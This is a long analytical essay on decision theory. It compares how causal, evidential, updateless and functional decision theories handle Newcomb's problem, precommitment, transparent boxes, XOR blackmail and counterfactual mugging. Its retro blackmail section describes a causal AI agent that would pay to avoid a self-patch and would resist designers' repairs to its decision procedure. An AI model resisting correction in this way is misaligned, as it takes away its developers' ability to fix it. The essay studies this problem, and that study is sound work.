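Yudkowsky and Soares imagine offering a causal agent two binding commitments. One is to one-box and takes effect before the prediction, and the other is to not smoke and takes effect before the cancer spreads. Citing Simon Burgess's 2004 work, they say the agent would accept the first and reject the second. They conclude that the two problems must differ in some way that matters for decisions, and they attribute the difference to the predictor, which, unlike a lesion, builds a model of the agent and reasons about it.

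But if the commitment to one-box takes effect after the prediction, the causal agent will reject it too, for the same reason. It would cost $1,000 without changing the chance of getting the million. The offers differ for a causal agent only because a commitment to one-box can come early enough to influence a predictor, whereas no commitment to stop smoking, however early, would prevent the lesion.

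A predictor can also look so early that the agent never has a chance to bind itself. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a predictor that bases its forecast on the agent's DNA at birth. A commitment to one-box made after birth has no effect on the forecast, so CDT recommends two-boxing however far ahead the agent plans. CDT would recommend one-boxing only if the agent could choose before its own birth and alter its genes. For a causal agent, then, which policy is best "ex ante", meaning judged in advance, depends on how far in advance it is judged and how the predictor works. Cooper and colleagues avoid this difficulty by using the evidential version of the idea, since EDT favors one-boxing as a policy from any starting date.

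Carlsmith describes another version, which he credits to Amanda Askell. The predictor is the agent's great-grandfather, long dead, who was right about 80% of the time and left the two boxes in the attic for the agent's eighteenth birthday. Under EDT, one-boxing is worth $800,000 and two-boxing $201,000, so the evidential agent still one-boxes. Carlsmith is a one-boxer too, but he finds the pull towards two-boxing stronger in this version. The story makes the fixed past more vivid without changing the structure of the problem. An agent that thinks one-boxing is right when the prediction was made yesterday needs a further reason to treat an eighty-year-old prediction differently.

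With computer programs, the predictor may work from a saved copy. The moment that counts for a causal agent is then the moment someone saved the copy, even if the predictor got hold of it much later. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, illustrate this with a prisoner's dilemma between a program and its own duplicate. Each side receives 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. The events happen in four steps:

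1. The agent may rewrite its own decision procedure.
2. Someone copies the agent.
3. The agent and the copy may each rewrite themselves.
4. They play.

At step 1, a causal agent reasons that the copy will inherit any change it makes to itself now. If it makes itself a cooperator, both will cooperate and it will get 2. Otherwise both will defect and it will get 1. So it rewrites itself. If it misses that chance and reaches step 3, the copy already exists and will cooperate with some probability p that the agent can't influence. Cooperating is then worth 2p and defecting 2p + 1, so the agent leaves itself as it is, and so does the copy. The agent's preferences and the payoffs are the same at both steps, but by step 3 it can no longer influence what the copy does. An evidential agent doesn't need to rewrite itself at either step, because it already cooperates on the grounds that its cooperating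 indicates that the copy cooperates too.

### Son of CDT

A causal agent that can rewrite itself might do so once and for all instead of waiting for particular problems. Soares and Fallenstein say that if it rewrites itself at time t, its new procedure will always choose whatever would have been best according to the causal relations as they stood at t. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay, dxu, says people now call the result "Son-of-CDT".

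Son of CDT one-boxes for every predictor that examines the agent after t and two-boxes for every predictor that examined it earlier. Suppose t is noon, and a causal agent is choosing which of two programs to adopt. The first always one-boxes. The second two-boxes if the predictor examined the agent before noon and one-boxes otherwise. A predictor that examines the agent in the afternoon treats the two programs alike. A predictor that examined it in the morning has already filled the boxes, so the causal agent chooses the second program, which gets $1,000 more than the first whatever the boxes contain.

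A causal agent can still choose the second program at noon even if it accepts that a good enough morning predictor foresaw the choice. Such a predictor will have filled the box only if the agent was going to choose the first program, so an agent that chooses the first gets $1,000,000 and one that chooses the second gets $1,000. But the causal agent evaluates its choice by what the choice will cause, and nothing it does at noon can cause a forecast made at nine. As dxu puts it, the new decision theory "continues to neglect correlations that existed prior to self-modification", even if the predictor could foresee how the agent's reflections would end.

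The exception has little effect if the agent won't know when the predictor looked. Suppose that the predictor is perfect, and that at noon the agent gives probability a to meeting one that has not yet examined it. Compared with a rule of always two-boxing, a rule of always one-boxing gains $999,000 with a later reading and loses $1,000 with an earlier one. Its advantage is

999,000a − 1,000(1 − a) = 1,000,000a − 1,000,

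which is positive if a exceeds 1 in 1,000. An agent that can't tell early readings from late ones should therefore one-box unless it is almost certain that the reading came first. Son of CDT loses the million only when it has good evidence about the date, as it does if the predictor announces that it worked from last year's backup.

A causal agent that expects to meet predictors should rewrite itself as soon as it can, because the change can't affect readings taken before it. Vladimir Nesov, in another comment on Carlsmith's essay, describes a CDT agent as gradually losing its concern for whatever it can no longer affect. On his account, turning into Son of CDT "stops further loss, but doesn't reverse past loss".

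### Retro blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein used a case of blackmail to try to show that someone could exploit a causal agent's indifference to earlier readings of its policy, whereas a predictor that rewards one-boxers seems harmless.

In the simpler of two versions, an AI system has grown rich on the stock market. A researcher can perfectly predict the behaviour of any program from its source code, and he obtains the system's code. He has also written a computer virus that would crash the market, costing him and the system at least $150 million each. Once he releases it, the virus stays dormant for a day, and he will deactivate it if the system pays him $100 million. Because he would lose money in the crash too, he releases the virus only if he is confident that the system will pay.

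Once the virus is out, a causal agent pays, since losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. An evidential agent also pays, because it already knows the virus is out and refusing would give it no evidence to the contrary. The researcher foresees that either agent will pay, so he releases the virus. Before he takes its code, either agent would pay up to $100 million for a way to bind itself to refuse, because he would then not release the virus.

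In the second version, "retro blackmail", the researcher gets a copy of the agent's original source code before the agent has a chance to rewrite itself. He decides whether to release the virus after that chance has passed. The agent could try to solve the problem by patching itself to refuse all such demands, but the researcher knows it will have this chance and uses the original code to predict whether it will apply the patch.

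To a causal agent, what the researcher's copy does is a separate event that it can't influence. Its possible results, in millions of dollars, are these:

| | The copy applies the patch | The copy does not |
|---|---|---|
| The agent applies the patch | 0 | −150 |
| The agent does not | 0 | −100 |

If the copy applies the patch, the researcher expects a refusal and never releases the virus, whatever the real agent does. If the copy does not, the researcher releases the virus and the agent is better off paying. The patch therefore never helps and sometimes costs $50 million. If s is the probability that the copy stays unpatched, a causal agent would pay up to $50 million × s to avoid the patch. Soares and Fallenstein point out that s could consistently be 1, in which case the agent would pay, for example, $49 million to stay vulnerable and then lose another $100 million to the researcher.

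The agent would refuse the patch even if someone offered it before the researcher had obtained the code, because the researcher will be working from the original version, which nothing the agent does now can change. The same holds for Son of CDT and for anything else a causal agent would turn itself into. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* suggests that causal agents have blind spots of this kind because they ignore their own way of deciding when they work out what causes what.

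Soares and Fallenstein say only that EDT suffers from a similar instability, without working through the case for an evidential agent. The researcher's copy runs the same program as the agent and faces the same choice. If the agent applies the patch, that is conclusive evidence that the copy does too, that the researcher expects a refusal, and that no virus will come. If it doesn't, that is conclusive evidence that the researcher expects payment and that the agent will lose $100 million. The agent's expected payoff is therefore $0 with the patch and −$100 million without it, so an evidential agent should apply the patch and be willing to pay up to $100 million for it.

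This reverses the outcome with Everitt and colleagues' contract, where the causal agent paid to bind itself and the evidential agent declined. Here the evidential agent pays to bind itself, and the causal agent pays to avoid being bound. The evidential agent needs a binding because it will see the virus before it decides whether to pay, so it can't count on its later self to refuse. The causal agent sees no benefit in binding itself because the researcher's copy dates from before it can do so.

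The evidential verdict doesn't require a perfect predictor. Suppose that the researcher correctly foresees whether the agent will apply the patch with probability a, and releases the virus whenever he expects payment. A patched agent then loses 150(1 − a) million on average, because it refuses to pay and suffers the crash whenever he gets it wrong. An unpatched agent loses 100a million. The patch is better if

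150(1 − a) < 100a,

which means a > 0.6. At 99% accuracy, the patched agent expects to lose $1.5 million and the unpatched one $99 million. The verdict does require that the agent not already be sure what its original program will do in this situation, since its choice would then tell it nothing about the copy. It also assumes that the researcher has let the agent's program run as far as the choice about the patch. If he only looked at how the unmodified program responds to threats, the patch would indicate nothing about his forecast, and an evidential agent would reject it too.

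An evidential agent can also be too late to benefit from committing. If it has not yet applied the patch when it learns that the virus is out, it already knows the forecast, and applying the patch would only raise its loss from $100 million to $150 million. The following table gives the most each agent would pay, assuming a perfect predictor and an agent that would otherwise expect blackmail.

| When the agent can bind itself to refuse | Causal agent | Evidential agent |
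|---|---|---|
| Before anyone copies its program | Pays up to $100 million for the binding | Pays up to $100 million for the binding |
| After the copying, before it learns what the researcher decided | Pays up to $50 million to avoid the binding | Pays up to $100 million for the binding |
| After the virus appears | Pays up to $50 million to avoid the binding | Pays up to $50 million to avoid the binding |

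A causal agent has reason to precommit only until someone takes the copy that the predictor works from. An evidential agent has reason to precommit until it learns the forecast, even if the predictor made that forecast long ago.

Retro blackmail is artificial. Its villain is honest, predicts perfectly and will risk $150 million of his own money, and the victim must be certain that it is the real agent and not the copy the villain is examining. The structure is less far-fetched, at least for software, because developers routinely keep old versions of programs. Anyone who holds the original version of a causal agent could set up a problem that began before the agent could prepare. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that designers can't rely on a causal agent to repair its own decision procedure, because the agent would resist some of the repairs.

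### Is CDT with precommitment enough?

Many people who first hear of these problems propose to keep CDT and add precommitment. A causal agent already knows that it should bind itself when it can do so in time, so perhaps it needs no new theory. In the comments on Carlsmith's essay, a reader called Dweomite presents this proposal as a dialogue between Alice and Bob, who are both convinced of CDT. They agree that two-boxing is correct for anyone surprised by Newcomb's problem, and that anyone who can precommit to one-boxing beforehand should. Alice then asks why they shouldn't precommit now, just in case. Bob thinks they are unlikely to meet that exact problem and suggests a commitment that covers the whole class of problems it belongs to. After a good deal of mathematics, and without ever doubting CDT, they arrive at something like the decision theories developed at the Machine Intelligence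 Research Institute, where Yudkowsky, Soares and Fallenstein worked.

If the predictor looks after Alice and Bob have finished committing, their commitment gets them the same million that an evidential agent gets. But an agent may not have thought of the problem before the predictor looks, or its commitment may be too narrow, covering one-boxing but not some other bargain that a predictor offers. Alice admits that the class of problems is hard to define and that she may be unable to keep a commitment she doesn't understand precisely. A commitment that is too broad will hold the agent to its plan even when it would want an exception, for instance when it meets Schwarz's demon, who rewards two-boxers.

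The agent must also be able to bind itself, because resolve alone won't make a causal agent take only one box. Replying to a reader who had assumed that a committed agent has no decision left to make, Carlsmith says we often don't think of commitment as closing off choice, since a person who has made a promise still chooses whether to keep it. A promise of that kind won't bind a causal agent unless breaking it would leave the agent worse off. The proposal therefore depends on contracts, penalties or the power to rewrite oneself. Software might be able to rewrite itself, but people generally can't, so most of them need outside help to bind themselves.

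Yudkowsky and Soares offer functional decision theory (FDT) as a way to do without opportunities to precommit. An agent that follows FDT treats its choice as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results, given that an accurate predictor's model of the agent computes the same function. In front of the boxes, it compares a world in which the function outputs "one-box" and the opaque box is probably full with a world in which it outputs "two-box" and the box is probably empty. It one-boxes without having precommitted, and Yudkowsky and Soares claim that it never needs a binding precommitment. But FDT is less precise than "CDT with precommitment", which is clear about what the agent should calculate. To apply FDT, an agent has to work out what would follow if a fixed function had a different output from its actual one, and Soares and Fallenstein conceded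 in 2015 that nobody had a fully satisfactory account of how to do this.

Predictors that looked before the commitment pose a different problem, which better planning can't solve. In his reply to Dweomite, dxu notes that Alice and Bob, who have become Son of CDT, would still two-box whenever the predictor had examined them before their conversation. A natural repair is to have the agent act as it would have bound itself to act at some earlier time. Soares and Fallenstein consider a version of CDT that chooses a whole policy in advance and carries it out whatever it observes. It refuses to pay in the ordinary blackmail case but pays in retro blackmail, because it still treats the researcher's copy as independent of the agent.

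The commitment would have to be backdated further, to before anyone wrote the original program. A change then would alter both the agent and the copy, just as an imagined change to a person's genes would alter both the person and a forecast based on their DNA. Even that would fail for two programs that reason alike but have no common origin, because no single earlier intervention could change both. Whatever date the agent picks, CDT gives it no reason to adopt the backdated rule, which by CDT's calculation loses the agent $1,000 each time it meets a predictor that has already looked. An agent that adopts the rule anyway may have a good policy, but it is no longer following CDT.

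A convinced two-boxer can reply that this is the right result. When Son of CDT takes both boxes from a predictor that looked before the commitment was made, it does what CDT recommends in Newcomb's original problem, and for the same reason. The two-boxer can also say that wanting to become a one-boxer doesn't show that one-boxing is rational. Carlsmith, stating the two-boxer's case, points out that if Omega paid millions to people who believed that Paris was in Ohio, it might be worth acquiring the belief, but the belief would still be false.

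The reply is fair, so earlier readings are unlikely to persuade anyone who isn't already inclined to one-box. Missed opportunities are more awkward for the two-boxer, who agrees that committing in time would have been worth up to $989,000 and has to admit that CDT offers no remedy to an agent that didn't commit.

Carlsmith himself rejects CDT, mainly because of a case that involves no predictors or rewards for strange dispositions. He imagines two perfect copies of a deterministic program in separate rooms with identical surroundings. Each can either send the other $1,000,000 or take $1,000 for itself. They are bound to do the same thing, so either both will get $1,000,000 or both will get $1,000. A causal agent would pay to become a cooperator before the copying, but one that hadn't done so would take the $1,000 afterwards. Carlsmith thinks the argument for cooperating is equally good at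 both times. If he is right, a causal agent that commits itself before the copying does the right thing, but its reason for doing so applies only before the copying, when it should also apply afterwards.

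## Predictors that ask what the agent would do after seeing something

In Newcomb's original problem, an evidential agent takes only the opaque box because doing so is good evidence that the million is there. If the agent sees into the box before it chooses, its choice is no longer evidence about the contents. If the predictor filled the box according to what the agent would do after looking, an evidential agent therefore needs a commitment as much as a causal agent does.

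### Two transparent boxes

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a version of the problem, due to Gary Drescher, in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in one box if it predicts that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, would leave the $1,000 in the other. The agent sees the contents of both boxes before choosing.

The table gives the average winnings from each of the agent's four deterministic policies if the predictor is wrong 1% of the time. The last column is for a different predictor, which fills the box if it predicts that the agent would take only that box after seeing it empty.

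| Policy | Predictor asks about a full box | Predictor asks about an empty box |
|---|---|---|
| One box whatever it sees | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| One box if full, both if empty | $990,010 | $10,990 |
| Both if full, one box if empty | $10,010 | $990,990 |
| Both boxes whatever it sees | $11,000 | $11,000 |

Drescher's predictor fills the box 99 times in 100 for an agent that one-boxes only if the box is full, and the agent collects the million. The other time, the agent finds the box empty and takes the $1,000, which adds $10 to its average payoff. If the predictor instead asks what the agent would do on seeing an empty box, the best policy is, oddly, to refuse the $1,000 and leave with nothing when the box is empty, but take both boxes when it is full. Because the agent would refuse the $1,000, it nearly always finds the box full.

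The best policy for one of these predictors is the worst or nearly the worst for the other, so an agent that wants to commit itself has to know which question the predictor asks. If it can't find out, it should bind itself to one-boxing whatever it sees, which earns at most $990 less than the best policy for either predictor.

With Drescher's predictor, neither an evidential nor a causal agent leaves the $1,000 behind if nothing binds it. Once the agent has seen a full box, the probability that the box is full is 1 whichever act it conditions on, so EDT values two-boxing at $1,001,000 and one-boxing at $1,000,000. CDT gives the same values. If the box is empty, both theories value two-boxing at $1,000 and one-boxing at nothing. The unaided policy of either agent is to take both boxes whatever it sees, which is worth $11,000 before the reading. (This leaves aside the chance that the agent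 is inside a simulation the predictor is running.)

Before the reading, either agent should pay up to $979,010 to bind itself to one-boxing on seeing a full box. After the predictor has looked but before the agent has, the causal agent would no longer pay. It thinks there is a 1% chance that the box is full, in which case binding would cost it $1,000, so it would need to be paid $10 to accept. The evidential agent would still pay $979,010, provided the predictor foresees late commitments as accurately as it foresees everything else. Once the agent sees a full box, binding no longer benefits either kind of agent, and each would need to be paid $1,000 to accept it.

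Yudkowsky and Soares add that an evidential agent would pay for a blindfold. They are right if the predictor forecasts what the agent will do with the blindfold on, because the agent then faces the original problem and will one-box. But the blindfold is useless if the predictor still forecasts what the agent would do on seeing two full boxes. The agent would take both if it saw them, so the predictor leaves one box empty.

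### Choosing not to look

Everitt and colleagues analyse a case where an agent can benefit from not looking, which they call "Newcomb with Looking". The boxes are the same as in the original problem, but the agent may look into the opaque one before choosing. The predictor forecasts which boxes the agent will finally take, with a 1% error rate, and the decision to look carries no information about the forecast.

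An evidential agent now makes two choices, and there are two ways to extend EDT to cover them. It can treat only its next act as evidence, or it can treat its next act and all its planned later acts as evidence. Let h be the history so far, a the next act, e what the agent observes after it, and π the plan for later acts. The two rules are then

act-based: V(h, a) = Σₑ P(e | h, a) · [u(e) + V(h, a, e)]

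policy-based: V(h, a) = Σₑ P(e | h, a, π) · [u(e) + V(h, a, e)]

The final term is the value of continuing the plan after observing e. No later acts remain at the last choice, so the rules agree there. The distinction makes no difference for CDT, so CDT has only one extension.

Everitt and colleagues calculate the value of six policies, assuming the box is equally likely to be full or empty before the agent does anything.

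| Policy | Act-based EDT | Policy-based EDT | CDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look, then one-box | 500,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Look, then two-box | 501,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |
| Don't look, one-box | 990,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Don't look, two-box | 11,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |
| Look, one-box only if empty | 500,500 | 500,500 | 500,500 |
| Look, one-box only if full | 500,500 | 500,500 | 500,500 |

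Under act-based EDT, looking in the box is a mistake. The decision to look is no evidence about the contents, so the agent expects to find the box full half the time. After looking, it knows what is inside, so its choice between the boxes is no longer evidence about the contents. If it leaves the box closed, one-boxing is still evidence that it contains a million.

Under policy-based EDT, an agent that plans to look and then one-box drops the plan if it sees a full box. Before the agent looks, the plan counts as evidence of a full box and is worth 990,000, the same as one-boxing without looking, so looking seems harmless. Once the agent has seen a full box, it values two-boxing at 1,001,000 and one-boxing at 1,000,000.

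For this reason, Everitt and colleagues require a plan to be time-consistent. Two plans are worth $990,000, but only the one that leaves the box closed qualifies. The policy-based agent therefore avoids looking too. It foresees that it would two-box after looking, which it values at $11,000, so it should pay up to $979,000 to keep the box closed. The act-based agent should pay up to $489,000. The causal agent takes both boxes either way and is indifferent to looking.

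The same requirement prevents a kind of wishful planning. Suppose a policy-based agent dislikes rain. It might plan to do something very out of character if it rains, hoping that because that behavior is unlikely, rain will be unlikely too. Everitt and colleagues reply that such a plan usually isn't time-consistent, since the agent would have no reason to carry it out once it was raining.

In the last row, one-boxing only on seeing a full box is worth $500,500, compared with $990,010 in Drescher's problem. The values differ because Drescher's predictor asks what the agent would do after one particular observation, while the predictor in "Newcomb with Looking" forecasts whatever the agent ends up doing. An agent that one-boxes only if the box is full will make either forecast come true, so its policy gives the predictor no reason to prefer one. No predictor could be reliable about an agent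 with the opposite policy, because that policy makes either forecast false.

The two forms of EDT behave alike in "Newcomb with Looking", but Everitt and colleagues also give an example in which they behave differently. Half of a population carries a parasite that makes people ill and attracts them to cats. Carriers pet a kitten 80% of the time when they meet one, and other people do so 20% of the time. The illness means a loss of 10 units, and seeing a doctor to be cured beforehand means a loss of 4. An act-based agent expects to lose about 4.3 if it stays at home, so it sees the doctor. A policy-based agent already counts its plan to leave any kitten alone as evidence of good health, so it expects to lose only about 3.5 at home and stays there.

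This result depends on the model giving people who meet no kitten two equally likely acts, even though the choice makes no difference. If they had nothing to choose, the same formula would put the expected loss from staying home at about 5.1, and the policy-based agent would see the doctor too. The detail matters because the formula conditions on what the agent actually does. It rules out histories in which the agent meets a kitten and pets it, but keeps every history in which no kitten appears, and in this example only carriers fail to meet one. An agent that could condition on what it would do if it met a kitten would put its chance of having the parasite at 20% and its expected loss at 2. So even policy-based EDT, as Everitt and colleagues define it, doesn't treat a policy quite as a predictor that reads policies does.

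### A deposit of $1,001

An agent that can't avoid seeing what is in the boxes can arrange to be penalised for taking both. We can add such an arrangement to Drescher's transparent boxes, assuming for simplicity that the predictor never errs. Before the predictor makes its forecast, the agent may deposit $1,001 with a third party, who will return the money only if the agent takes one box. The agent's net winnings are then as follows.

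| | Box full | Box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Deposit, then one-box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Deposit, then two-box | $999,999 | −$1 |
| No deposit, then one-box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| No deposit, then two-box | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

After making the deposit, the agent is a dollar better off taking one box, whether it sees a full box or an empty one. The predictor predicts this and fills the box. The deposit is like the $300,000 contract, except that it is useful to the evidential agent.

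Whether the evidential agent sees that a deposit would be useful depends on how it thinks ahead. It might list the outcomes that are possible with an infallible predictor and look for the best. The best is to one-box and get $1,000,000, which is possible with or without a deposit. The deposit therefore seems to make no difference, and the agent would turn it down if there were even a small charge.

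The mistake is to include an outcome that the agent will never bring about. Without the deposit, it will take both boxes when it sees them, whatever it now hopes. In what decision theorists call sophisticated choice, an agent first works out what it would do at each later point, then compares only the outcomes those actions would lead to. Here the agent will one-box if it makes the deposit and two-box if it doesn't, so it compares $1,000,000 with $1,000, and the deposit is worth up to $999,000.

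Reasoning backwards from the last choice can also go wrong. At that point the contents of the box are settled, and two-boxing pays $1,000 more. If the agent still treats the contents as settled when it considers the deposit, the deposit only stops it from taking an extra $1,000. For each choice about the deposit, the agent has to work out again what a predictor who foresaw the result would have put in the box.

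A causal agent will make the deposit only before the forecast. An evidential agent will make it at any time before looking, as long as it regards the deposit as evidence about the forecast. In Everitt and colleagues' model, an act-based agent treats the act of looking as no evidence about what is in the box. If it treated the deposit the same way, it would refuse the deposit too. With an infallible predictor, refusing would be an error, because anyone who makes the deposit will one-box on seeing a full box, and the predictor will have foreseen this.

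### A letter about termites

Both agents need a commitment in the transparent Newcomb problem. Yudkowsky and Soares describe another case, XOR blackmail, in which only the evidential agent needs one. ("XOR" means "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is true.) The case is based on one by Soares and Fallenstein, in which a researcher demands $100 million from a wealthy artificial trader that fears a scandal.

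A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and forecasts what she would do if she received a certain letter asking for $1,000. The predictor sends the letter if exactly one of two things holds:

- the house has no termites, and she would pay on receiving the letter
- the house has termites, and she would not pay on receiving the letter.

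The letter explains all this. Yudkowsky and Soares don't say how likely termites are, so suppose that the chance is 1%.

| Policy on receiving the letter | Termites (1%) | No termites (99%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | No letter; loses $1,000,000 | Letter; loses $1,000 | $10,990 |
| Refuse | Letter; loses $1,000,000 | No letter; loses nothing | $10,000 |

The chance of termites is 1% under either policy. The policy affects only whether the letter comes when the house is sound or when it is infested. People who would pay get it when their houses are sound, and people who would refuse get it when their houses are infested. Refusing is better by $990 on average, because a payer has a 99% chance of receiving the $1,000 demand.

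An evidential agent pays nevertheless. Once it has the letter, it reasons that if it pays, the house has no termites and it loses $1,000, whereas if it refuses, the house has termites and it loses $1,000,000. By the same reasoning, it would pay any demand up to $1,000,000. If the predictor asked for $900,000, an agent that pays would expect, before the letter comes, to lose $901,000, compared with $10,000 for one that refuses. The evidential agent can see this in advance, so it should pay up to $990 to bind itself to refuse the $1,000 demand, and up to $891,000 to bind itself to refuse the $900,000 demand.

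A causal agent doesn't need to be bound to refuse. Nothing it does after the letter arrives can affect whether the house has termites, so it keeps its $1,000. That is already the best policy, so a commitment to refuse would neither help nor harm it. In retro blackmail, by contrast, it would pay to avoid being bound to refuse.

The result doesn't depend on an infallible predictor, and Yudkowsky and Soares call it a trivial exercise to put in a fallible one. Suppose the predictor is wrong 1% of the time about what the agent would do. An agent that receives the letter and refuses should then put the chance of termites at one half, because the letter is as likely to have been sent by mistake to someone without termites as correctly to someone with them. Refusing has an expected cost of $500,000, while paying has an expected cost of about $1,102, including a very small remaining risk of termites,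 so the evidential agent still pays. Judged before any letter arrives, a policy of paying is worse than a policy of refusing by about $980.

The tickle defence doesn't seem to help either. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, an evidential agent pays even if it has perfect self-knowledge and knows that it will pay. It would refuse only if it gave paying a probability of zero.

That is correct for a predictor that foresees the act itself, including any lapse from the agent's policy, but not for one that knows only the policy. Suppose the second kind of predictor has sent the letter. If the agent knows that its policy is to pay, it can infer that the house has no termites, and an unforeseen refusal would save it $1,000 without changing that inference. If it knows that its policy is to refuse, it can infer that the house has termites, and an unforeseen payment would be wasted. EDT recommends refusing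 in both cases, so with this predictor, knowing its own policy is enough to lead an evidential agent to refuse.

Paying can be the better policy in a similar case. Suppose the predictor sends its letter to everyone and has already put termites in the houses of those it expects to refuse. An evidential agent pays without needing to precommit, and this is right by the standard of the best earlier policy, because payers lose $1,000 and refusers lose $1,000,000. A causal agent refuses because paying can't change whether the termites are already there, and it ends up with termites. Before the forecast, it would have paid up to $999,000 to bind itself to pay. In both this case and XOR blackmail, paying is evidence that the house has no termites. But paying is a bad policy in XOR blackmail because the agent's policy there affects only whether the letter arrives, not whether the house has termites.

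### A ride out of the desert and a lost coin toss

The philosopher Derek Parfit devised a better-known equivalent of Drescher's transparent boxes. A hitchhiker is dying in the desert, and a driver offers a ride into the city if the hitchhiker will withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver can't enforce the agreement but detects lies with 99% accuracy. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, dying is as bad as losing $1,000,000.

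Neither a causal nor an evidential agent pays once it is in the city, because it is already safe and paying would neither help it nor be good news. A hitchhiker who knows this can't honestly promise to pay, so the driver leaves them behind 99 times in 100, for an expected loss of $990,000. A hitchhiker who would pay is left behind only when the driver makes a mistake, and expects to lose $10,990. The difference is $979,010, the same as the value of a commitment with two transparent boxes, where leaving the $1,000 in its box corresponds to handing over $1,000 in the city.

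Yudkowsky and Soares observe that some philosophers would pay the driver but take both boxes, and they suggest that the way the stories are told explains this. Readers picture the money on the table in the box problem and death in the desert in the hitchhiker problem. Failing to pay the driver also betrays someone who saved one's life. They conclude that intuitions so sensitive to framing deserve little trust. But for anyone who minds betraying people, the betrayal is a real difference between the cases. If the hitchhiker would give up more than $1,000 to avoid breaking the promise, then paying is the best act even after reaching the city, and neither EDT nor CDT needs a commitment. The cases are equivalent only for an agent that cares about nothing but the money and its life.

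In both cases, an agent with the better policy still does well in the situation where it makes its sacrifice. The hitchhiker who pays is alive, and the agent that leaves $1,000 behind has a million. In Vladimir Nesov's counterfactual mugging, an agent that is asked to pay gets nothing for doing so. Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The agent chooses whether to pay knowing that the coin has landed tails.

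According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, agents that follow EDT or CDT both refuse to pay. The agent knows that the coin landed tails, so paying would neither cause it to receive $10,000 nor be evidence that it will. But before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Both agents should therefore be willing to spend up to $4,950 to commit themselves to paying. The causal agent has to commit before Omega makes its prediction, and the evidential agent has to commit before it learns how the coin landed.

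The LessWrong Wiki also reports Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that the agent should pay if Omega makes the offer repeatedly, because paying now improves its chance of getting $10,000 in the next round. In that case a causal agent can pay without any commitment, since paying influences later predictions in its favor. The case is difficult only if the agent expects never to meet Omega again.

The two agents choose differently in a symmetrical version. Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, and afterwards gives the agent $10,000 if it would also have paid had the coin landed the other way. An agent that always pays is certain to gain $9,900, and an agent that always refuses gets nothing. A causal agent refuses, because paying on heads has no effect on what it would have done on tails. But an evidential agent that isn't already sure of its policy has a reason to pay. It would decide in the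 same way on heads as on tails, so paying in one case is strong evidence that it would have paid in the other and will therefore receive the $10,000. Committing in advance to pay is worth up to $9,900 to the causal agent and little or nothing to the evidential one.

### Acting as if already committed

When a commitment would have been valuable, an agent could act as it would have bound itself to act, without ever making the commitment. This is the idea behind updateless decision theory. An updateless agent picks the policy that was best before it observed anything about its situation, then does what that policy prescribes for what it observes. According to the LessWrong Wiki, such an agent pays in counterfactual mugging because its decision bears on what happens if the coin lands heads as well as if it lands tails.

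An updateless agent is defined much like a policy-based EDT agent, but they behave differently in "Newcomb with Looking". The policy-based agent valued looking and then one-boxing at 990,000, the same as one-boxing without looking, but had to reject the plan because it would change its mind on seeing the money. The updateless agent can carry out the plan because it doesn't re-evaluate its options after looking. It is indifferent to looking and takes one box, which Everitt and colleagues describe as the winning behaviour in this problem. Neither form of their sequential EDT does this, and nor does their sequential CDT.

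Yudkowsky and Soares reach the same results with functional decision theory, under which an agent that sees a full box still imagines the forecast changing with its choice. If the predictor errs 1% of the time, the agent values one-boxing at $990,010 and two-boxing at $11,000, the same values the corresponding policies have before the predictor reads the agent. In XOR blackmail the agent refuses to pay, because its answer affects the conditions under which it gets the letter but not whether it has termites.

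Yudkowsky and Soares give three arguments for acting this way. First, EDT and CDT agents would bind themselves to one-boxing if given advance notice, and they think that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it should also be rational to act predictably as though one had. The second argument concerns the value of information. Economists generally hold that a rational agent should never expect to be worse off for learning something, since it can always ignore what it learns, yet an evidential agent would pay not to see into a box. An updateless agent has no reason to pay, because learning what is in the box doesn't make it abandon its policy. Third, such agents get more money on average. Yudkowsky and Soares regard this as the argument that gives the other two their force.

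The main objection is that an updateless agent knowingly gives up a gain. In front of two full boxes, it sees that one act pays $1,001,000 and the other $1,000,000, and it picks the smaller sum. In counterfactual mugging, it hands over $100 knowing that it will get nothing back. This violates a principle that the philosopher William MacAskill calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent that is certain what each of its options would bring should choose the one that brings the most.

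The cost can be much greater than $1,000. In another of Yudkowsky and Soares's cases, a blackmailer threatens to release damaging information using a program that she can't stop once it is running. Being blackmailed costs the victim $1,000 if it pays and $1,000,000 if it doesn't. The blackmailer starts the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay. If she wrongly predicts payment 0.09% of the time, an agent that refuses loses $900 on average, $100 less than an agent that pays. A functional decision theorist who is blackmailed therefore refuses, even though it knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake and that refusing will cost it $1,000,000. If her error rate were above 0.1%, the same agent would pay.

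Defenders reply that it is misleading to look only at the agent that has received the letter or sees the full box. Of every 100 agents that would take both boxes, 99 find the predictor's box empty, and they miss out on the million because they were ready to take the extra $1,000. The objector can accept all this and, like the two-boxer in the original problem, endorse binding oneself in advance. But the objector can still deny that an agent who already sees the million gains anything by leaving the $1,000.

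The two sides agree on what each policy earns but differ over whether the agent should choose from its present position or an earlier one. The difference has no practical effect for an agent that learns the rules in time and can bind itself, since a bound evidential or causal agent gets the same money as an updateless one. The updateless agent does better only when there was no chance to bind oneself beforehand, for example when an agent first hears of the predictor with the full box already in front of it.

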